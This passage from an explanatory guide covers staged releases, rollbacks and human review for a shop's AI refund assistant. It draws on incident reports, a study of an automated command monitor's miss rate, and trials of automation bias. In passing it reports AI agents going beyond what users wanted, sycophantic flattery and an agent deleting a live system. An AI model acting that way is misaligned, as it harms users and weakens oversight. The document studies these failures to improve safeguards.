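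To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure at least once, the shop needs about 30,000 conversations, or 15 days of the 1% canary. If the staff notice only one such failure in five, they need 150,000 conversations, or 75 days. Better detection could save the shop those extra 60 days. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises asking how thoroughly a drug trial looked for adverse effects before trusting a count of zero.

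A larger canary would also be faster. At 5%, the shop reaches 30,000 conversations in three days, and if it notices failures at once, it need not harm more customers than it would at 1%. A small canary mainly protects against common faults. If one conversation in ten goes wrong, a 1% canary harms 200 people on the first day and a 5% canary harms 1,000. It makes sense to look for common faults at 1% and then widen the release to look for rarer ones.

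Refunds are harder to test this way because there are fewer of them. On a typical day with 2,000 refunds, a 1% canary handles only 20. Even a month without a wrong refund would show only that the error rate is probably below 0.5%. But at £25 each, those 20 refunds total only £500 a day, so the shop can afford to move to 5% or 25% fairly soon. Clerks can check every refund in the meantime.

Often the question is whether an existing problem has become more common. If the error rate rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

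**n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. For a rise from 2% to 2.5%, the formula gives about 14,000 conversations per group, which the 1% canary takes a week to collect. For a rise from 2% to 4%, about 1,100 are enough, which takes half a day. The shop can shorten the test because so many customers are still on the old version that the canary needs only about half as many conversations. A full week is still sensible, because people may ask different questions at the weekend.

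This assumes that somebody marks every conversation correctly. If the shop relies on the automated judge from the launch gate and the true error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, the share of replies that the judge fails rises only from 11.6% to 12%. Detecting that increase takes about 100,000 conversations per group instead of 14,000.

Engineers will also want to look at the results long before the week is over. If they apply an ordinary significance test every hour and stop at the first bad result, they will reject many good versions by chance. A sequential test corrects for the repeated looks. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) ran one every hour while raising the share of users daily, with steps such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. In its trials with a deliberate fault, the test detected the fault after an average of about 9,000 to 11,000 samples.

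### Wider shares and the cost of waiting

Some problems appear only when many people have the new version. If the new version passes 10% of conversations to clerks, a 1% canary gives them 200 extra cases a day, which they can handle. At full release they would get 20,000 a day. The payment system may also slow down under the load. At 25%, the shop can see the queue growing and still send customers back to the old version.

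The whole plan takes nearly four weeks, which is reasonable for the first version that can pay refunds, but a team that spent four weeks on every new line in the prompt would soon start bypassing the process. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests offline tests followed by 24 to 48 hours at 5–10% of traffic. At the shop, two days at 5% would provide 20,000 conversations, enough to detect the half-point rise if the marking is accurate. A new model needs longer. GitLab, which makes software for storing and managing code, allows one to two weeks in its *Model Migration Process* for a simple update from the same provider and one to two months for a complex change.

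### Keeping each customer on one version

The shop should assign versions by customer, not by message. Its software can convert each customer number to a fixed value from 0 to 99 and give the new version to everyone with a value of 0. To reach 5%, it adds customers with values from 1 to 4, and those who already have the new version keep it.

Unless each customer is assigned to one version, a customer might begin a conversation with one and finish it with the other. The new version could offer a replacement kettle that the old version cannot order. This would also spoil the comparison, because the failure would be counted against the old version even though the offer came from the new one. Google gives a similar warning about a canary whose response changes the user's next request. Even with fixed assignments, the analysis should account for customers who come back often, because ten complaints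 from one person are weaker evidence than one complaint each from ten people.

The disadvantage is that a faulty version keeps harming the same people. Anthropic had a similar problem in August 2025, when an error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the error affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it, and some people had a much worse experience than the low average suggested. The shop should watch for customers with repeated failures, and its staff should be able to move individual customers to the old version by hand.

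### What a rollback needs

A rollback requires the old version to still be available. One method, blue/green deployment, keeps two complete copies of the system and moves traffic between them. This makes a rollback almost as simple as changing a setting, but it takes twice the computing resources. Shutting down the old servers gradually as the release widens uses fewer resources, but the team has to keep enough of them to serve all users again if it rolls back.

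If the shop rents its model from a developer, it can't roll back once the developer withdraws the old model, even if it has spare servers. If the new model then causes trouble, the shop may have to switch to a third model that it has hardly tested. GitLab aims to finish replacing a discontinued model at least two to four weeks before the provider's cutoff. A team that rolls back its model also has to restore the old prompt, since wording tuned for the new model may work badly with the old one. GitLab controls both the model and the prompt with feature flags, software switches that the team can turn on for a small share of users and turn off if there is trouble.

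The old version must also be able to read whatever the new one has written. Suppose the new assistant records a completed refund as a code instead of a sentence, and the shop then rolls back. If the old assistant doesn't recognise the code, it may tell a customer that no refund exists. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes how to avoid this in two phases:

1. The team releases a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one.
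2. After a few days without trouble, it releases a version that writes the new format.

If the second release fails, the team returns to the version that reads both the old and new record formats. It can't safely go back any further while records in the new format remain.

Finally, companies have to test rollbacks and have their staff practise for emergencies. Amazon's engineers install a new version on about half of their test servers, then on all of them, and then roll it back in the same way. They once missed a fault because each service in the test environment ran on a single server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side. During two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare's security systems kept employees from the tools they needed. Its engineers built emergency routes to 18 key services, and more than 200 people took part in a drill for the company's *Code Orange* plan on April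 7, 2026. Even a well-staffed company can be slow to roll back a release. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back GPT-4o.

A rollback restores the previous version of the software but doesn't undo what the newer version did. The shop can cancel refunds that are still in the two-hour hold, but it has to look for earlier mistakes case by case, which it can do because the audit log records which version handled each conversation.

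### Three changes to Claude Code

The trouble with Claude Code in spring 2026 shows how hard it can be to recognise a bad release without a clean comparison. The three changes already described ran on different schedules:

| Change | Live | Reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Long thinking made the screen seem frozen | Anthropic restored a higher default |
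| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | To make resuming a session cheaper and faster | Anthropic fixed the bug |
| Length limits added to the prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Claude Opus 4.7 wrote too much | Anthropic removed the limits |

Anthropic deliberately chose the lower default effort. In its tests, this made the agent slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. When users complained, the company made the effort setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic eventually called the decision "the wrong tradeoff".

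The bug did more obvious damage. The agent kept working while losing track of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also caused some users to reach their usage limits faster than expected.

The lower effort and the bug were live together for twelve days. Users' symptoms depended on the model, the date and whether they had left a session idle, so together the symptoms looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's use reproduced the problems.

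Staff use failed to catch the bug partly because many employees weren't using the public version. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The length limits, 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, were released because the tests covered too little to reveal the problem.

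In some respects, users had better evidence than the company's tests provided. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms match closely. InfoQ also quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning mainly to save money. In its own explanation, the company mentions both speed and the cost to users.

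Anthropic promised to run broad tests for each model whenever it changes the prompt, and to have more of its staff use the exact public version. It also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might make the agent less capable. During a soak period, the change stays at one step of the rollout while the team watches it.

Gradual rollouts would probably have helped most with the lower default. If random groups of users had kept the high setting, Anthropic could have compared their complaints with everyone else's within days. The bug would have been harder to find because it affected only resumed sessions, so an average over all sessions would have diluted its effect. For the length limits, if the 3% drop that Anthropic later found was from 70% of tasks completed to 67%, about 3,800 tasks per group would be enough to detect it. That is few for such a popular product,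 but someone would have to know whether each task had succeeded. Anthropic already had canary groups in 2025, but they missed its three bugs that summer, partly because the evaluations weren't sensitive enough.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

An outage at the security company CrowdStrike, though not caused by AI, shows the risk of releasing an update to everyone at once. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small update to the program that protects its customers' Windows computers, and the computers that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, but by then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

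CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update contained rules for detecting attacks, each with 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the program never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The software that checked new rules missed the problem because it was also designed on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

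CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program itself in steps, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike applied none of this to the detection rules, which it classed as configuration, not code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company relied on a stress test from March, on the checking software and on the success of four earlier rules. Even if those rules had been comparable to the new one, four successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of about 50%.

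A canary release would almost certainly have caught this fault, because the fault crashed computers almost immediately. The rollback was quick, but it didn't repair machines that had already crashed, and the number of computers online didn't return to about 99% of its earlier level until July 29. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each. Customers can decide when and where to install them.

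Cloudflare had the same gap between code and configuration, and it led to an outage of about two hours on November 18, 2025. A settings file for its bot detection model doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that carried customers' traffic. The cause was a database change that engineers were introducing gradually. The gradual release gave little protection because the database produced a new settings file every five minutes, and each file went to the whole network at once. Good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team suspected an attack (Cloudflare, 2025).

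The shop's prompt, help pages and refund rules are configuration too, so changes to them need a canary release as much as a new model does. If an employee mistakenly changes the return period on a help page from 30 days to 60, the assistant may give the wrong answer in thousands of conversations that day.

Speed sometimes matters, and both security companies had reason to act before attackers did. The shop might let staff press the off switch or lower a refund cap everywhere at once, because they have rehearsed both. Other urgent changes can go through the steps in a few hours. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes to its whole network are "rarely necessary".

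### What the steps miss

Some harms take longer to appear than a canary release lasts. If the assistant wrongly tells customers that they have 60 days to return a kettle, the first complaints will come after the 30-day limit has passed, when everyone already has the new version. Thieves also need time to find a weakness and tell each other about it, and most won't bother with a feature that only one customer in a hundred can use. The shop could keep 1% of customers on the old version for three months and compare the two groups to detect slow changes. But it would have to maintain both versions for that time, and those customers would still have the old version's faults.

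The shop would need three million conversations, or 15 days of its entire traffic, for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Customers will therefore probably find such failures after the release is complete, and the shop has to rely on its caps and payment holds to keep the damage small.

Harms that customers like, such as GPT-4o's flattery, can make a release look better at every step. If the new version approves refunds just because customers sound upset, satisfaction rises, complaints fall and fewer cases reach the clerks, so alarms on those measures won't stop the release. To find the problem, someone has to check a random sample of refunds to see whether the shop owed the money.

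## Making human review catch errors

A random sample of refunds shows the shop how often the assistant is wrong, but most of the money has gone by the time a clerk reads the sample. To prevent a mistake, a clerk has to see the refund before it is paid and notice what is wrong with it. Clerks can't read every refund, so the shop has to choose carefully which ones they review. It also has to arrange the work so that they check those refunds properly, because choosing the right ones doesn't help if clerks approve everything they see.

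### Which cases to review

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 of its hardest refund requests, such as those with a blurred photograph or a disputed delivery. The assistant gets 200 of them wrong, a far higher rate than for ordinary requests, and the clerks have time to review 300. A random sample of 300 would contain about 60 of the errors. The 300 decisions the assistant is least sure of might contain 120.

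Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method for making this choice and testing whether it works. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and most of the researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI. The method looks for the cheapest review policy that meets a chosen reliability target. In its simplest version it has three steps:

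1. The agent works through cases with known answers and states how confident it is in each answer.
2. On half of the cases, the team looks for a confidence threshold. The company would accept answers at or above the threshold and have a person review the rest. The team picks the cheapest threshold that meets the target, which usually means the one with the fewest reviews.
3. The team fixes the threshold and tries it on the other half. The policy qualifies only if the results show, with 95% confidence, that its true reliability meets the target.

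The calculation behind it is simple:

**reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review**

The unseen cases matter because a threshold may do well by luck on the cases the team used to choose it. When the researchers aimed for exactly the target in the second step, only 46% of the policies qualified in the third step. When they aimed five percentage points higher, 95% did.

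A test of the method covered 16 AI systems and 750 medical audits. In one type of audit, the system reads an intensive care patient's records and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the audits right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

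The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. On the half of cases where it was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. Across the 16 systems, this ability had almost no correlation with accuracy. A shop that compared the two models only on accuracy would think them equal and might pick the one that needs a third more review.

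The method hardly worked for some systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. GLM-5.2 needed review for 10.9% of its cases and scored 76.2% on the unseen half, but it did not qualify because that score was too close to the target to rule out luck.

A target of 76% is also modest, since the best systems got 75.7% without any review. At a target of 85%, people had to review more than 90% of each system's cases. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is rough too, because both policies overshot the target, reaching 82.8% and 85.6%. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that comparing systems over a range of targets is fairer than using a single one.

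### What READY assumes about reviewers

No clinician reviewed any of these cases. The researchers assumed that a case sent to a person would end up right 90% of the time. This assumption also explains much of the trouble at the 85% target, because the second step adds five points and so aims for 90%, the same accuracy the researchers assumed for human review.

For each policy to qualify, a minimum share of the reviewed cases would have to end up right. The calculated minimum was 67.7% with Sonnet 5, 80.5% with GPT-5.4 and 89% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The 89% minimum leaves almost no room for mistakes by tired reviewers.

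These percentages include cases that were right before review. If Sonnet 5 was about equally accurate on both halves, roughly 46% of the cases it sent for review were already right. Reviewers would then have to correct about four in ten of its errors for the policy to qualify, and about eight in ten to match the 90% assumption, without making any correct answers wrong.

Reviewing only low-confidence decisions would miss errors the assistant makes with high confidence, which may include refunds to a thief with a sharp photograph and a good story. Clerks should therefore also review the largest refunds and a small random sample of the rest. The shop would also need to add a limit on losses, because READY otherwise counts every error equally, and a wrong refund of £60 matters more than one of £5.

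### Whether reviewers notice

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that tested how many errors human reviewers catch and compared their review with an automated check. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask most users for permission before running a command. In "auto mode", a second model checks the commands instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

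A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check, run on the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

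Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a drop, but some of it may come from differences between the testers, since people who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has described the same problem. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, he thinks human approval isn't necessarily the "gold standard" and compares reviewers to hospital staff who hear so many false alarms that they stop responding. Amazon sells services for running AI agents, and Hembree (2026) notes in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that those services are worth more if no person has to approve each step.

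Anthropic has a similar interest. It designed the study, tested its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. A programmer who could lose a year's work might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The 13.6% figure may not apply to other kinds of review, but it is low enough that nobody should assume a rate of 90% without testing it.

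The 89% also calls for some caution. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

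The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because the two groups of users may have been doing different work and because another model judged the harm.

### What missed errors do to the result

The shop can now finish its calculation for the 1,000 hard refund requests. Without any review, 80% of the decisions are right. The table shows the share that would be right if clerks reviewed 300 of them:

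| Errors that clerks catch | 300 least certain decisions (120 errors) | 300 random decisions (60 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92% | 86% |
| Half | 86% | 83% |
| 13.6% | 81.6% | 80.8% |

If clerks catch half of the errors in a well-chosen 300, the shop does as well as it would if perfect clerks reviewed a random 300. But if they catch only 13.6%, the choice of cases hardly matters, and the shop pays for 300 reviews that correct about 16 errors and raise accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

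Even this assumes that clerks never overturn a correct decision. The assistant got 180 of the 300 least certain decisions right. If the clerks wrongly overturn one in ten of those, they add 18 errors while correcting 16, so the shop would make two fewer errors without their review.

### Wrong advice and trained doctors

Bad advice from AI seems to affect doctors too, even though they have more training and more time for each decision than testers clicking through prompts, who may be unusually careless. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did so, according to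 NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The researchers put serious errors into three of the six suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, so if the wrong suggestions affected only their own cases, the loss on those three was about twice as large.

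It is unclear how much of this was automation bias, because no group worked without AI. A doctor who rejected every wrong suggestion would still have lacked the help that the other group got. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that all the doctors in the trial were trained, so it shows that the course didn't fully protect them, but not whether it helped.

Sánchez also reviews a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that a missing warning can mislead a reviewer as much as a wrong one. At the shop, a clerk who sees no fraud warning may look less closely for fraud.

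Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. In another experiment in the review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

A better display may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a randomised trial with 72 doctors. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions for six cases, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each case. Three other language models from different families supplied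 the ratings. Doctors with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

The traffic light directs the reviewer's attention to particular parts of the screen, much as READY's threshold directs it to particular cases. If all three models make the same mistake, a wrong answer could get a green light, and the reviewer might check it less carefully than if there were no light.

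*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classification program could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors did little copying, but it doesn't show that they would have caught the chatbot's errors.

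### Dividing the work in breast screening

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. In the trial's AI group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect possible cancers.

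*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. That means about 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44% reduction reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The radiologists found more cancers with less work. Sánchez gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. More detection isn't always better, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

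| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AusDoc's headline overstates the evidence. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error ranges from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that the AI method was no more than 20% worse, and it did. The trial included nearly 106,000 women in a real screening programme, so it provides much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment with a few dozen doctors.

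The trial probably succeeded partly because the AI couldn't clear a woman by itself. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the second radiologist focused on the women at highest risk. Sánchez suggests it also helped that a radiologist can check a marked area easily by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial didn't show whether the scores or the help with detection mattered more. It also used one AI system in one country and didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

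Results from other screening programmes vary. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that the share of women called back for more tests fell in a Danish programme but rose slightly in a Spanish one. It also points out that whoever sets the threshold for a second reading determines how much work the AI saves. If a software vendor promises the shop 44% less reviewing, the shop should ask which threshold gives that figure and how many errors it lets through.

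### When adding a person helps

MASAI succeeded, but many earlier experiments in combining people with AI did not. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

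The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% and the two together reached 90%. This may be because people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

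Decisions between fixed options, such as approving or rejecting a refund, generally went worse than tasks in which people created something. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between person and machine in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

This evidence is now partly out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that most of the experiments used classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, and that they predate the leading language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro's group looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that the problem was going away.

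The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests otherwise. They found the same pattern as in 2024, with generative AI and an almost entirely new set of studies. The loss was somewhat larger, though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with better results in 2026, so the shop shouldn't rely on them yet.

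Before it designs its review, the shop should find out whether the assistant or its clerks decide each kind of request more accurately. It could take 500 settled requests and have the assistant decide them alone, clerks decide them alone, and other clerks decide them with the assistant's help. If the assistant is better at checking delivery dates, letting a clerk overrule it there will probably do more harm than good. Clerks should get the cases that depend on photographs of damage if they judge those better. The law may also require a person to oversee some decisions, regardless of who is more accurate.

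### Fewer and larger decisions

The clerks' attention is limited, so the shop should use it for decisions that need it. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. This suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a command. It doesn't prove that they catch more errors in plans, because most single commands are harmless and a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else.

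At the shop, a refund might involve looking up the order, judging the photograph, choosing the amount and writing to the customer. If the clerk had to approve each step separately, 300 refunds would take 1,200 clicks. It is better to show the clerk the finished case once, with the order, the photograph and the amount on one screen.

Reviewers can decide some similar cases as a group. If 400 customers bought kettles from a faulty batch, a senior clerk could decide whether the whole batch qualifies for refunds and check 20 of the orders. A mistake would affect all 400 customers, so the clerk needs more time than for an ordinary refund, and the limit on bulk refunds must still apply.

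### Planted errors

The shop can measure what share of errors its clerks catch by planting some, as Anthropic's vendor did. If the clerks review 300 cases a day, the shop could add six invented cases with known mistakes, such as a refund for an item that the customer never returned. After 17 days it would have about 100 results. If the clerks caught half of the planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%.

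The shop can use the same figure to estimate how many real errors the clerks miss. Suppose they catch half of the planted errors and find 30 real ones in a week. Their queue probably contained about 60 real errors, so they missed about 30. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so the shop should copy them from past mistakes and keep adding new kinds.

Software must block payment of the planted refunds whatever the clerk decides. The shop should also tell its clerks that it plants errors, but not which cases are planted. With perhaps ten planted cases per clerk, the results are far too uncertain to judge individuals. Clerks who fear for their jobs may also start rejecting valid refunds to be safe. The shop can watch for this by checking how often clerks overturn correct decisions.

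### Time to look

At two minutes each, 300 cases take ten hours to review. Five clerks could each review 60 in two hours and spend the rest of the day on other work. Anthropic's results suggest breaking up those two hours, though a limit of 50 cases in a row would be a guess, because checking a refund takes more thought than clicking on a prompt. The shop can use its planted errors to find a better limit.

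The time available should determine the number of reviews. If the queue doubles after Christmas and the manager asks everyone to keep up, each case will get one minute, and the clerks will approve most of them on sight. The shop should instead let some refunds wait. It could also lower the confidence threshold so that fewer cases go to the clerks, but it should first use settled cases to check how many more errors that would let through.

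### An independent first judgement

A clerk who sees the assistant's decision first may simply agree with it. The shop can show the clerk the request, the order and the photograph, and reveal the assistant's decision only after the clerk has entered their own. If the two differ, a second clerk decides.

Breast screening offers some support for this. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists judged each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found that this worked better than conventional reading. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar advantage in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. This was because people and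 AI made different errors that cancelled out, which can't happen when a clerk copies the assistant's errors.

Deciding first takes longer. If each case takes three minutes instead of two, the clerks can review 200 cases in the same ten hours instead of 300. The extra time is worth it if their catch rate, measured with the planted errors, rises from 40% to more than 60%.

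## Assigning responsibility for a model's decisions

Some wrong refunds will get through however well the shop arranges its reviews. If the assistant proposes a refund to a thief and a clerk approves it, the manager may blame the clerk, the clerk may blame the assistant, and the engineers may point out that the clerk made the final decision. The shop should settle who is responsible before this happens, because afterwards everyone involved will prefer the answer that suits them.

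### Three roles

Being responsible for a decision can mean making it, having the power to change it, or being accountable for it. The owner of a small shop who refuses a refund at the counter is responsible in all three senses. When a company uses an AI assistant, these responsibilities are divided. The assistant refuses the refund, a clerk can reverse the refusal, and the company owes the customer the money if the refusal was wrong.

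People who argue that "a person must remain responsible" often don't say which role they mean. They may mean that a clerk should decide every refund, in which case the shop would need far more clerks. It would cost far less to let customers reach a clerk with the power to pay, or to require a named manager to explain the error rate to the directors. The shop can do both even if the assistant decides nearly everything.

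A model can make decisions, and a second model can sometimes change them, as in Claude Code's auto mode. But no model can be held accountable for a decision, since it has no money to compensate anyone. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the word "autonomous" obscures this. Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while Kantian philosophers use it for a being that can choose its own principles. A company that blames a failure on "autonomous behaviour" draws attention away from its own choices. If an agent deletes a live system, for example, people defined its permissions, designed its training and approved its release.

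### When a person should decide

There are four common reasons for having a person make the decision: someone's rights are at stake, the harm is irreversible, people disagree about the values involved, or the person affected needs somebody to hear an appeal. One objection to all four is that if a machine makes fewer mistakes, insisting on a person means that more people suffer from wrong decisions.

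When rights are at stake, the reply is strong but incomplete, because a low average error rate can hide unfairness. Suppose 10,000 customers are owed refunds, and 1,000 of them write poor English. The assistant wrongly refuses 100 of those 1,000 and 100 of the other 9,000. Clerks would wrongly refuse 3% of each group, or 300 customers. The assistant makes a third fewer mistakes, but it is more than three times as likely as a clerk to refuse a valid claim in poor English. Clerks have biases too, and the assistant's may be easier to measure, since the shop can submit the same request twice with only the wording changed. The risk of unfairness is therefore a good reason to compare error rates between groups and to give clerks the cases that the assistant handles unfairly, but not to give them every case.

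The reply is strongest when the harm is irreversible. A customer who could permanently lose £2,000 in store credit should want whichever decision-maker makes fewer mistakes. One advantage of people is that they work slowly, so a careless clerk might wrongly close a few accounts in a week, while a faulty version of the assistant could close thousands overnight. But the shop can also slow the assistant down with caps and delays, such as the 30-day suspension before an account closes. A person matters more when the decision can't be delayed, such as whether to send armed police.

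Accuracy means little when people disagree about values. Suppose a customer dropped a kettle the week after his wife died and asks for a refund that the rules don't allow. The shop could measure how often the assistant agrees with its clerks on such cases, but that would treat the clerks' values as the standard. No test can establish how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one payment to a thief, either. People have to make these choices, though they can usually set a rule once instead of deciding every case.

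The best reason for involving a person is to hear appeals. A second model may make the same mistake as the first, even though it could process appeals in seconds and might be right more often than a tired clerk. The customer may also be complaining that the rule itself is unfair, and somebody at the shop must be able to consider that. These are stronger reasons for giving a person the power to change decisions than for having a person make every initial decision.

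### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents with automated systems in which a person who had little control takes the blame. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She writes that blaming this person protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted in Memex's *Moral crumple zones*).

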